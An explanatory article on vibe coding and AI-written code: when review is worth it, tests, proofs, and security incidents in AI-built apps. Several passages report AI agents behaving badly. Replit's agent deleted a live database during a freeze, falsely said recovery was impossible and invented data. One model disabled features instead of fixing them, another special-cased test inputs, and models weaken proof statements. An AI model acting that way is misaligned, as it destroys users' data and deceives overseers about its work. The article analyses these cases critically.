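# When to let AI write your code: low-stakes projects, learning and the value of understanding

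## Vibe coding, and two separate questions about delegated code

Code is the set of instructions that make up a computer program. For most of the history of computing, a person who wanted a new program had to write the code or find someone who could. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write it from a description in plain English. Delegating code means having a model write it instead of writing it yourself. Vibe coding is the most complete form of delegation, in which a person builds software with a model without reviewing the code it writes.

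Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake in the code would do and on what the person loses, if anything, by not writing it. People often treat these as one question.

Some bugs, or mistakes in code, are easy to notice because the program stops and shows an error message. Others let the program keep running but produce wrong results, perhaps for months. The usual defence is a code review, in which another programmer reads a change before it goes into the product and asks about anything that looks wrong. When a model has written the code, the reviewer is often the person who asked for it, and review means reading and testing the code until they can explain what it does.

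### How much the tool leaves to the person

Autocomplete works inside the programmer's editor and suggests code to complete the current line or the next few. The programmer is still writing the program and sees each suggestion before accepting it.

When a person describes a program to a chatbot, it replies with a block of code that the person has to put into a file and run. A columnist for the technical publisher O'Reilly worked this way in early 2025 as an experiment. The columnist never corrected the code by hand, but had to paste each answer into a file, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

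Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience whose weblog follows these tools closely, defines a coding agent as software that wraps a language model and gives it tools to use. The agent opens the project's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again until it reaches the goal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released such agents between February and June 2025, according to *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025). The person only has to state the goal and judge the result.

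AI coding tools changed quickly. In a post that Tsai (2025) excerpts in *Vibe Coding*, the programmer Steve Yegge dated the wave of autocomplete to 2023, chat to 2024 and agents to the first half of 2025.

### What the name covers

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 social media post, which Willison (2025) reprints in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described dictating requests to an AI code editor, even for trivial changes, because he was too lazy to find the right line. He accepted every edit unread and pasted in error messages without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code had grown beyond what he could follow without a lot of reading, but he considered the method "not too bad for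 throwaway weekend projects".

In a follow-up that the O'Reilly columnist quotes, Karpathy wrote that he rarely vibe codes completely, and that he more often still looks at the code and tries to learn over time how the pieces work.

Much of the discussion dropped Karpathy's restriction to weekend projects. Within six weeks the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica* had featured the term, and people were applying it to any code that a model had helped to write. Yegge embraced the wide sense: "it's vibe coding if you didn't write it by hand", however closely the person watches. A year later, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) complained in *Agentic Engineering* that people used this "suitcase term" for both weekend hacks and disciplined professional work. Its meaning has continued to shift. Bonifacic (2026), writing for the technology site Engadget in *What is vibe coding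 and why does it get so much hate?*, explained it as less about having AI build software from scratch than about letting it deal with hiccups along the way. That explanation keeps little of Karpathy's description beyond pasting in error messages.

Willison had tried to stop this in March 2025 by proposing that vibe coding should mean only building software with a model without reviewing the code. He argued that once a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, the result is ordinary software development, even if a model wrote it. He was happy for people to vibe code low-stakes projects and proofs of concept (programs built to find out whether an idea works, then thrown away), and had published more than 80 such experiments himself, so he did not mean the term as an insult. The narrow sense is more useful because, unlike the wide one, it separates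 code that somebody has read from code that nobody has, the distinction that matters most for safety.

Karpathy and Willison still use "vibe coding" roughly that way in 2026, and both have wanted a second name for the careful kind of work. Willison suggested "vibe engineering" in October 2025, only partly as a joke. Karpathy introduced "agentic engineering" on 4 February 2026, in an anniversary post reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), and within three weeks Willison conceded that Karpathy's term was winning. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), an on-stage interview that spring, Karpathy explained that vibe coding raises the floor, so that anyone can make software, while agentic engineering maintains the quality of professional software and leaves the engineer as responsible for the product as before. By then he was "vibe coding all the time" on his own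 side projects. Willison was also making computer games that autumn without looking at the code at all, which he calls the "classic sense of the term" in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026).

In practice, it has been hard to keep professional programming separate from vibe coding. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, from May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would depend on. He compared this to using an image-resizing service from another team in a large company, whose code he would not read unless something broke. The comparison made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and because each time unread code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. Sometimes there is simply too much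 code to review. Rick Brewster, who makes the image editor Paint.NET, used Claude to write a replacement for a Windows graphics component so that the editor could run on Linux. In a passage that Willison quoted in September, Brewster explains that he could not possibly review the replacement's 180,000 lines, when the rest of the editor comes to about 700,000 after more than 20 years of work.

People leave code unread largely because it is now so often right. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the change to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model whose work in a coding agent he did not routinely have to correct. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software site, gives the same month, and its author, who has programmed for almost four decades, has written no code by hand since late 2025. A year later, Willison summed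 up his first weeks with Claude Fable 5.2 by saying that the strongest models can build nearly any program a person can imagine and clearly describe. Adapting Anthropic's models to a new family of chips once took dozens of engineers months. In 2026, according to the company's investor presentation, which Willison excerpts, its Mythos model did it in three days with almost no human help. Models can still fail in strange ways. Willison reports that when GPT-6 Astra was assigned to fix the problems from a security review at Spawn, an online game whose agents change the live code every hour, it turned off the insecure features instead of repairing them. Describing a program clearly also takes some skill, and Willison thinks his own exchanges with agents would be "moon language" to most people.

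### Two questions, four programs

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they don't change how much harm a mistake would do or whether the person had a reason to write the code themselves.

The stakes of a program are the harm a mistake in its code could do, and to whom. Willison draws the line at software for other people, because it holds their information and can hurt them, while a bug in a personal tool hurts only its owner. Review becomes more worthwhile roughly as that harm grows. The question about understanding is whether the person needs or wants to know how the code works, or to gain the skill of writing it. Unlike the stakes, which depend on the program and the people who rely on it, the answer depends on the person delegating the code and their plans, so two people can delegate the same program and only one of them be worse off for not having written it.

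The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Willison quoted in January 2026, gives the example of renaming a week of photographs so that their names begin with "hawaii2025" instead of "IMG". Programmers write a line of code for this, and everyone else renames the files one at a time. If the code is wrong, some photographs get the wrong names, but nothing worse can happen as long as the owner kept a copy. The owner also has no reason to study the code, since it will run only once. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made much the same choice on a larger hobby project involving guitar pedals. A hobby project is a program made for oneself or for pleasure, with no customer or employer depending on it. He had Google's Antigravity write the Python tool that displays the audio, and remarked that he knew more about analog filters than about Python.

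A beginner's first game is about as harmless. When Willison had GPT-5.6 Sol make a game about thieving raccoons in August 2026, each raccoon had one eyeball swollen into a giant sphere above its head, and two short messages fixed it. But many people make a first game to learn to program. In October, Willison used an ordinary chat app to ask Claude Opus 5.5 for a spot-the-difference game about trees. His request was two sentences long, and about three hours later he had a finished game with music. A beginner who did the same would get a game and some practice at describing games but little practice at programming, which is a loss only if they wanted to learn to program.

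The answers are reversed when an expert is in charge of a payment page. Karpathy's app MenuGen turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payments company, and his agent matched each purchase to an account by email address. Anyone who used a different address for each would have paid and received nothing, and a quick test with a single address would not have caught the error. Karpathy already knew the right design, a permanent ID for every user, and would have learned nothing by typing it out. An expert in that position can let the agent write the code but needs to check it, because customers could lose money.

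Suppose a trainee on a hospital's software team has AI write their first program, which calculates drug doses from body weight, and the code treats pounds as kilograms. Every dose comes out at more than twice the correct amount. The trainee has also missed practice that would help them spot such errors in other people's code, which will soon be part of their job. A senior colleague's review could remove most of the danger to patients, but it would not improve the trainee's skill. Using invented patients, as an exercise, would make the mistake harmless, though the trainee would still have to write the code to get the practice.

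The two answers are not completely independent. High-stakes code requires some understanding, because nobody can properly review a payment page without finding out what is in it. But a person can understand one program that well without becoming a better programmer.

### Performance, comprehension, learning

Researchers who study AI and programming measure three outcomes separately. Task performance is how good the finished program is, with whatever help the study's rules allow. Code comprehension is knowing what a particular program contains, how it behaves and how to change it. Learning is gaining a skill or concept that the person can later use on other programs without help.

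In March 2025, Karpathy vibe coded an iPhone app in Swift, a language he had never used, and had it running on his phone in about an hour. That is excellent task performance, but it doesn't measure learning. He said he learned some Swift in the process, which may well be true, but a working app would look the same if he had learned none. We also can't tell from the app whether he could have found his way around the code a month later.

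A program can run even when its developers don't understand it. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, in a piece that Willison quoted in February 2026, describes a student team that by week seven or eight could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She calls this lack of understanding cognitive debt. Willison recognised it from his own projects, where he had been adding whole features without reading the code and was getting lost. Owners can recover at least some of that understanding by having an agent write a guided walkthrough of code they never read.

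Learning is harder to observe, and people can lose skills as well as gain them. The O'Reilly columnist learned useful things from generated code, such as how a spreadsheet program looks when it uses an unfamiliar data library, but still expected steady vibe coding to erode the skills of someone who programs only occasionally. Researchers can measure task performance while the person uses the assistant, and comprehension by asking about the program or having the person change it unaided. To measure learning, they need to give the person a new problem without the assistant, ideally some time later.

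## When mistakes in code are cheap

Someone who doesn't want to learn from a program still has to decide whether to read its code. The argument for leaving it unread is that careful reading is slow, and for many programs a mistake would do too little harm to justify the time. Pahl (2026) puts careful review at 100 to 200 lines an hour. His team accepted 27,757 lines from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in one month. Reviewing them all at 200 lines an hour would have taken about 138 hours, most of one person's working month.

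### What makes a mistake cheap

In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks treats programming with AI as constant risk assessment. She combines three factors: the impact if something goes wrong, the probability that it will, and how likely she is to catch it. She suggests that programmers imagine being on call, when any failure at night would wake them, and ask at what point they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

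How easy a mistake is to detect depends partly on whether ordinary use reveals it before it does damage. A chart with its axes swapped looks wrong at once, but a sign-up form that leaves its database open to strangers still works for everyone who signs up. Willison now values two weeks of daily use above good tests and documentation, because an agent can produce both in half an hour. Two weeks of use would expose the swapped axes but probably not the open database.

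Harm matters less if the owner can undo it. Someone with a backup might spend an hour restoring lost photographs, but money is harder to get back. Willison has seen "horror stories" about people whose vibe-coded programs called a paid online service with no spending limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges.

Those charges fell on the people who had skipped the reading, but a private tool can also hurt others, for instance by flooding a website with requests or leaking private data that its owner pasted in. A program with only one user isn't necessarily low-stakes for that user either. The writer Craig Mod, whom Willison quoted in March 2026, spent about five days building his own accounting software with Claude. It takes US and Japanese tax requirements into account and prepares his expenses for his accountants. He finds the data easy to spot-check, but a wrong total could still end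 up in a tax return. According to Randall, in *someone still has to sign it*, several of the companies that supply the models will defend customers against copyright claims over generated code, but none will cover the cost of code that is wrong.

How long the code will be used also matters. A script that renames photographs runs once, while its owner watches. A program that stays in use receives inputs its author didn't anticipate, and it eventually needs changes. The programmer James Shore, whom Willison quoted in May 2026, calculated that if people who produce code faster write twice as much, and each piece costs twice as much to maintain, their total maintenance costs quadruple. Even if each piece costs the same to maintain as before, the total doubles.

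People can often limit the harm from mistakes without reading the code. ezyang (2026), a programmer writing about a developer tool called tlparse, suggests keeping experimental features separate from stable ones, letting users return to an earlier version when an update breaks something, and having people run the tool on their own machines so that no single release reaches everyone at once.

### When reading is worth the time

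Reading the code is worthwhile when the expected loss from mistakes outweighs the effort of reading. The expected loss is the average loss over many programs of the same kind. It equals the chance of a damaging mistake, multiplied by the chance that it goes unnoticed until the harm is done, multiplied by the size of the loss.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. The assumptions are a reading speed of 150 lines an hour, a value of $40 an hour for the photo owner's time, and $100 an hour for a professional's.

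| | Photo sorter, with a backup | Sign-up form holding 2,000 people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 lines | 600 lines |
| Chance of a damaging mistake | 10% | 5% |
| Chance it goes unnoticed | 50% | 80% |
| Loss | $40 (an hour restoring files) | $60,000 ($30 a person) |
| Expected loss | $2 | $2,400 |
| Cost of reading | $40 | $400 |

The owner of the photo sorter should leave its code unread, but whoever runs the form should have somebody read its code. If the photographs were worth $2,000 to their owner and had no backup, the expected loss from the sorter would be $100, more than the cost of reading the code. Even then, copying the folder first would be a better use of the owner's time than reading the code.

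The rule assumes that the reader would find the mistake, and readers often don't. Mark Seemann, a programmer who strongly favours code review, admits in *AI generated tests as ceremony* (2026) that he has looked at plenty of code, judged it correct and later found defects in it. If a professional would catch only half of the form's damaging mistakes, reading the code saves $1,200 on average, still a net gain of $400. Someone who can't read code saves nothing by looking at it, so Willison advises beginners to ask a more experienced person before they share a vibe-coded program.

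The loss also has to include what other people would lose. Suppose a leak would cost the form's owner only $2,000 in lost business. An owner who counted nothing else would calculate an expected loss of $80 and leave the code unread, even though the 2,000 people who signed up carried most of the risk. Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single failure would be irreparable, as with a fatal dose of a drug.

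The chance of a mistake is hard to estimate from experience. If 80% of damaging mistakes go unnoticed, an owner who has used many programs without reading their code and seen few problems has weaker evidence that mistakes are rare than it seems.

The effort of reading code varies too, and Bowman (2026) argues in *Against Vibes* that it is one of the main things that decide whether a model is useful. Bowman once forgot the name of a program and asked an agent to "install that x11 fake gui thing". Finding the command by hand would have meant a tedious search, but he could recognise the right one-line command at a glance. He can also check code quickly in Racket, a language he knows well, but would rather write C himself than check a model's. It is also possible to review only part of the code. ezyang points out that people who don't have time for a line-by-line review wrongly conclude that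 they might as well not look. The owner of the sign-up form could start with the part that decides who can see the data.

### What a proof of concept is for

A proof of concept is the clearest case of code that nobody needs to read, because its maker intends to delete it. The idea of throwaway code is much older than AI. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks argued that nobody plans well enough to get a new kind of system right the first time. The blog post *Plan One To Throw Away* quotes his conclusion: "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow."

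O'Reilly's online edition of the chapter *Plan to Throw One Away* opens with Brooks's comparison to chemical engineering. Engineers who can remove salt from water in a laboratory build a pilot plant before a factory, to learn how the process behaves in larger quantities and outside the laboratory's protection. Brooks thought the first version of software would be a throwaway whatever anyone intended. Managers could plan for that in advance or, as quoted in the commentary *Mythical Man-Month* (2011), "promise to deliver the throwaway to customers".

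AI models have made the first version of a project much faster to build. Jenny Wen, a design lead at Anthropic, argued in a September 2025 talk that designers should lean on prototypes instead of finishing a long sequence of research and sketches before building anything. Willison, who calls himself a compulsive prototyper, added that building in the wrong direction used to waste months but might now waste only a few days, so people can try riskier ideas.

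Lalit Maganti had wanted for eight years to build tools for checking and formatting SQLite database queries, but dreaded working through more than 400 grammar rules. Claude Code did enough of that work to produce a working prototype, which showed that the idea was feasible. Maganti then threw the prototype away and started again. Because the code was so easy to change, Maganti had kept postponing the important design decisions, which left the code confusing. The second version took much longer and needed far more human decisions.

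A stronger model can sometimes improve throwaway code later. In January 2026 Willison vibe coded pwasm, which lets Python run programs in the WebAssembly format. About ten months later he gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, and after 42 recorded changes pwasm handled almost all of the WebAssembly specification. He still labels it an alpha version and says he wouldn't trust it at all.

A working demo shows that the program can do its job at least once, with the inputs its maker tried, and that may be all the maker wanted to know. It doesn't show that the program could handle thousands of users or a malicious one, that anyone could safely change it next month, or that little work remains. A vibe-coded demo is usually closer to Brooks's laboratory than to his pilot plant, because it runs on its maker's computer with data the maker chose.

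In 2026 a Thoughtworks team spent a week building an airline application with agents writing all the code. The application ran, and the team judged it 80% done. But the build, the automated process that combines everyone's changes and checks them, failed so often that people could easily have stopped noticing. Rachel Laycock, whose account appears in *Recent Changes* (Fowler, 2026), concluded that "Built is not the same as working in production", meaning in use by real customers. Fowler thinks nobody can tell whether a program built mostly by agents works until it has run in production for a while and survived several rounds of changes.

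### Code a person can explain

In March 2025, Willison's "golden rule" for code he meant to keep was that he would not commit it (add it to the project's permanent record) unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. A programmer can skim code and find it plausible, but explaining it requires knowing what each part does. The rule also means that at least one person knows where to look when the program breaks.

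By May 2026, Willison had loosened the rule and was not reading his agents' routine code. By August he had written that the key skill is to instruct an agent confidently and then verify confidently that it made the change correctly. He thought reading every line was sometimes the way to verify a change but had never been the most effective way. The case for skipping the reading therefore depends on how good the other checks are.

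### Trust without reading

Programmers rarely inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. *the tests are the code now* (2026) compares agents to compilers. On this view, people write the tests, agents "compile" them into a program, and the code in between becomes a black box. If the program fails, somebody left out a requirement, and the fix is to add the missing test.

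Böckeler rejects the comparison between language models and compilers because only compilers give repeatable, predictable results. Two programs that pass the same tests can behave differently on every input the tests leave out.

An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests take little effort, and Willison no longer considers them optional when an agent writes the code. But *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that they cover only a finite number of inputs. They can also miss faults that don't change the answer. If the time a program takes depends on a secret key, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program, even if it passes every test.

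An agent that can see the tests may also write code that works only for those tests. In early 2026, Bowman spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that he could have written himself in 300 to 400 lines. The program passed the tests he had given it, but when he read the code, he found that Claude had tried to treat particular names from those tests as special cases.

Tests that a model writes for its own finished code are weaker still. Seemann argues that programmers learn to trust a test by seeing it fail before the code works and pass afterwards. A model that adds tests to existing code skips that step, so some of its tests may be unable to fail. He suggests breaking the code on purpose to check that the tests fail. In a November 2026 article on Fowler's site, Matteo Vaccari recommends keeping the tests as data that a person can read, which also makes it easier to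 stop agents from changing them.

The best evidence for relying on tests comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it in another programming language, at a cost of about $165,000 in model use. The rewrite took 11 days and produced a million new lines, more than anyone could have read in that time. Sumner relied on tests with a million individual checks, on models that reviewed the code adversarially, and on correcting the agents' process whenever something went wrong. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". But Bun already had its tests and an old version that defined the right behaviour, and a new program has neither.

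The security company StrongDM has tried to build that kind of assurance from scratch. Its AI team's rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how the team hides its test scenarios from the coding agents so that the agents can't tailor the code to them. Agents also built imitations of the services the product connects to, such as Slack and Google Docs, and simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations.

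This is a strong defence against the kind of special-casing that Bowman found. It leaves open whether the scenarios include what real customers will do, and whether the imitations match the real services where the public documentation is wrong. It is also expensive, since StrongDM's guideline is to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the question of responsibility, because existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work. At StrongDM, no human reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitations.

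A sandbox is a locked-down space where a program can run without reaching anything else. Anthropic's Artifacts feature, for example, runs code inside a web page, lets it load only approved libraries, and blocks requests to other sites. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake by keeping it away from other people's data and servers, but it doesn't make the code correct, so a tax calculator in a sandbox can still give the wrong tax.

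A second model can notice problems that a user wouldn't. Willison had Claude make an animation of Timsort, Python's sorting method, and the animation ran and sorted its bars. When he asked GPT-5.4 to review the code, it replied that this was only a simplified method inspired by Timsort, which someone watching the bars probably wouldn't have noticed. In September 2026 he and Alex Garcia used three models to audit Datasette, his program for publishing databases, and the models helped them find "some very subtle bugs". They then spent almost a week reviewing the fixes. For most of the bugs, one person wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, so both had looked at it.

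Reviewing models may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, and they can't check the code against a requirement that nobody wrote down. Attackers can use them too. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted in April, argued that defenders now have to spend more on finding the holes in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

A machine-checked proof covers every input. Lean is a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs about them, and a small trusted program checks the proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human help. Claude then proved, as no set of tests could, that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

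The proof establishes only that statement, which would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged in both directions, so it matters that the Lean version had also passed zlib's existing tests. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models sometimes replace the statement they have to prove with an easier one that doesn't mean the same thing.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the rewritten library in April 2026, running it more than 105 million times on random and malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the library's code. It did crash the program with a 156-byte file that was falsely listed as containing exabytes of data, a bug that remained because nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archives. It also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs,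 which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. People who rely on a proof can skip the code, but somebody still has to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it is the right one. De Moura acknowledges that this decision is not purely technical for a medical device or a voting system.

### What better models change

Better models make a damaging mistake less likely, but they don't reduce the harm it would do. Bowman predicts they may also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because the errors will be subtler and people will trust the output more.

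Suppose a new model cuts the chance of a damaging mistake in the sign-up form from 5% to 0.5%, and the other invented numbers stay the same. The expected loss falls to $240, so it is no longer worth paying somebody $400 to read all 600 lines. Reading only the 100 lines that control who can see the data would take about 40 minutes and cost $67, which would still be worthwhile if most of the danger lies there. So with better models, fewer projects need review, and less of the code in each needs reading. The photo sorter was never worth reviewing. If the form held medical records and a leak cost $300 a person, the expected loss would be back at $2,400, even with the better model.

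## What happened when people relied on code nobody had read

Since early 2025, security researchers have found thousands of apps that let strangers read their databases, and many of these apps were built by people who never looked at the code. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security checks or compete with the tool at fault, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem. In the main cases, though, someone independent found the same flaw.

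### Open databases

Many of these apps come from Lovable, a service that turns a description into a working website, and keep their data with another company, Supabase. When someone opens such a site, their browser requests data directly from the Supabase database, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's code. Supabase intends the key to be public and relies on rules inside the database, called row-level security, to control which rows each visitor may see or change. If those rules are missing or too loose, anyone with the key can read whatever the database holds.

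Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, came across the problem in March 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that makes websites from LinkedIn profiles. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes editing one of the page's requests and getting back the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same edit on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It worked on 170, about 10%, and returned phone numbers, payment details and the developers' keys to paid services. The script didn't log in anywhere, so it would have missed any hole behind a login page.

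Lovable denied the problem at first. In April it added a security scanner, which according to Palmer checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. He tested Linkable again in May. A rule now applied to logged-in users, but a request sent without logging in bypassed it, and Palmer could add a record for himself marked as paid. By then an engineer at the data company Palantir had independently found the same flaw and posted about extracting people's debts and home addresses. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, marks it as disputed because Lovable says customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data. Palmer believes many of those customers had no idea they were exposing anything.

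Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, spread quickly in late January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of the code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the key to its Supabase database. Because the access rules were missing, the key let them read and change every table. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they could reach login tokens for 1.5 million agents, tens of thousands of email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts. Anyone with the tokens could have posted as any agent.

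Repairing Moltbook took about three hours and several attempts. The first fixes stopped strangers from reading the sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit other people's posts. After that was fixed, Wiz found another table with 29,631 email addresses. Jameson O'Reilly, another researcher, had found the open database independently. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that his team had seen the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

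Reading the code would have helped only someone who knew what to look for. The key in the page looks alarming but is harmless if the access rules are right, and Palmer himself first mistook it for the problem. The fault is a missing rule, which is easy to overlook when skimming code that otherwise looks fine. A quicker check is to log out, or log in as someone with no special rights, and request another user's data.

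The same fault was still common in late 2026. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a study by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The study found a forum with more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages open to anyone, more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers. Lovable described the problem as industry-wide. Supabase has since changed its default. According to Abbi Labs, which sells security monitoring, new tables have been closed to browser requests since 30 October unless the owner opens them. The change protects people who never read their code, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

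### An agent with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles, and then wrongly told him that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Replit recovered the data, according to an interview with its chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. Lemkin lost time and a good deal of confidence, but apparently no data permanently.

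Lemkin could have read every line of his app without preventing this accident, though people often cite it as a case against vibe coding. The agent did the damage by running a command while it worked, which it could do because it had access to the live database. An instruction in a chat doesn't take that access away. Giving the agent a copy of the data to work on instead, or a password that let it read the live records but not delete them, would have prevented the damage.

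Limits of that kind would not have helped Linkable or Moltbook, where the agents finished the job and left the data open. *The Register*'s story about Lemkin, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), describes how the agent also made up data. That is hard to notice for someone who judges an app by the agent's reports and what appears on the screen.

### How often generated code is insecure

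*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 vibe-coded apps that were live on the public internet. The researchers started with 74,800 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that bore traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept 9,041 in which a model had made the first recorded change and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. Of these, 8,695 were web apps and 984 were running publicly. They picked the 200 at random from the 984.

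Two coding agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, then audited each app twice, with different security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 distinct suspected flaws by merging duplicates. Another agent tried a harmless attack on each one, and two of the researchers checked the flaws that remained. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about six per app.

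Of the 200 apps, 91% had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. The most common were failures of access control (which include the open databases), faulty logins, and injection, in which a visitor types text that the program runs as a command. One healthcare provider's app exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 91% is less informative than it looks because Deng and colleagues didn't run the same audit on apps written by people. Four AI audits followed by attempted attacks would probably find flaws in many of those too. The severity ratings are more worrying, since an app with a critical flaw is at risk however common such flaws are elsewhere. The labels on the changes show that hardly anyone edited the code, but not whether a person read it.

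Deng and colleagues also tried stronger models, better software around the model, and more careful prompts. Nearly all of these reduced the number of flaws. Prompts aimed at production-ready software and an agent set up specifically for security worked best, though flaws remained. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a 2025 benchmark, had agents carry out tasks from real software projects. More than 70% of the code that worked correctly also contained a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The paper concludes that prompting is an inadequate defence and that organisations in sensitive fields should require security review. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt can remove many flaws and still leave one that matters. The benchmark figure also depends on which tasks were chosen, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary apps.

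Earlier measurements fall in a similar range. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable, on prompts chosen to invite known kinds of mistake. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that the security company Veracode found flaws in nearly half of generated code, and in more than 70% of the Java. The paper's own scan of seven early-stage products found weaknesses in several. These studies used different tasks and definitions of a flaw, so comparing them can't show whether models are getting better.

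Other researchers have scanned many more sites with a much simpler test. The results for apps that use Supabase vary a lot:

| Sites | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, March 2025 | Edit the home page's requests to ask for everything | 170 (10%) returned data they should have protected |
| About 300,000 websites that use Supabase, September 2026 | Ask for a table called "users" | 16,326 (5%) had readable tables, and 9,104 (3%) held personal data |
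| 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase, November 2026 | Record what the site sends a visitor who hasn't logged in | 24,664 (71%) sent database entries, and 7,403 (21%) sent email addresses |

The first row is Palmer's scan, the middle one is by the security company UpGuard, and the last is Crissy Field's. UpGuard's researchers blame apps built by AI coding agents, according to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026). But their sample took in any site on Supabase, including those that programmers wrote by hand, so the 5% is not a rate for vibe-coded apps. It could be too low even for the sites it covers, because the test would miss a table with another name, such as "profiles".

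Crissy Field's 71%, by contrast, overstates the problem, because many sites are meant to send data to everyone, such as a shop showing its prices. Even the 21% includes public contact addresses and test data, and the firm warns that its sample, taken from a public archive of the web, doesn't represent all Lovable apps. Earlier, in May, Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. Estimates range from 3% to nearly 50%, depending on the test and the sample, so it is safest to assume the fault is common enough to be worth checking for in any Lovable app with real users.

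None of these audits tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer such mistakes. But a better model won't secure a database that an older one left open last year, in an app that is still online, unless the owner asks it to check.

### Changing code that somebody else generated

Unread code can also cause problems later, when someone has to change it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomised trial of whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to work on. They registered their plan in advance and had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

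In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web app for finding recipes, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend the recipe search further without AI. The study tested whether those who inherited AI-assisted code would be slower or leave the code in a worse state.

People who inherited AI-assisted code weren't measurably slower than the others, and their code wasn't measurably worse. Their median time was 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, but times varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than half the time (p = 0.56). Code quality was also similar, averaging 8.49 and 8.44 (p = 0.24) on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. Automated tests covered a median of 70% of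 the code in both groups.

This null result doesn't rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 extra minutes would be a serious delay on a job of two or three hours. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase handed in a valid solution. If those who received confusing code gave up more often, the results would not show it. There were also small differences of style. People extending AI-assisted code more often made an overcomplicated piece of it worse (55% against 31%), but they more often cleaned one up too (20% against 9%).

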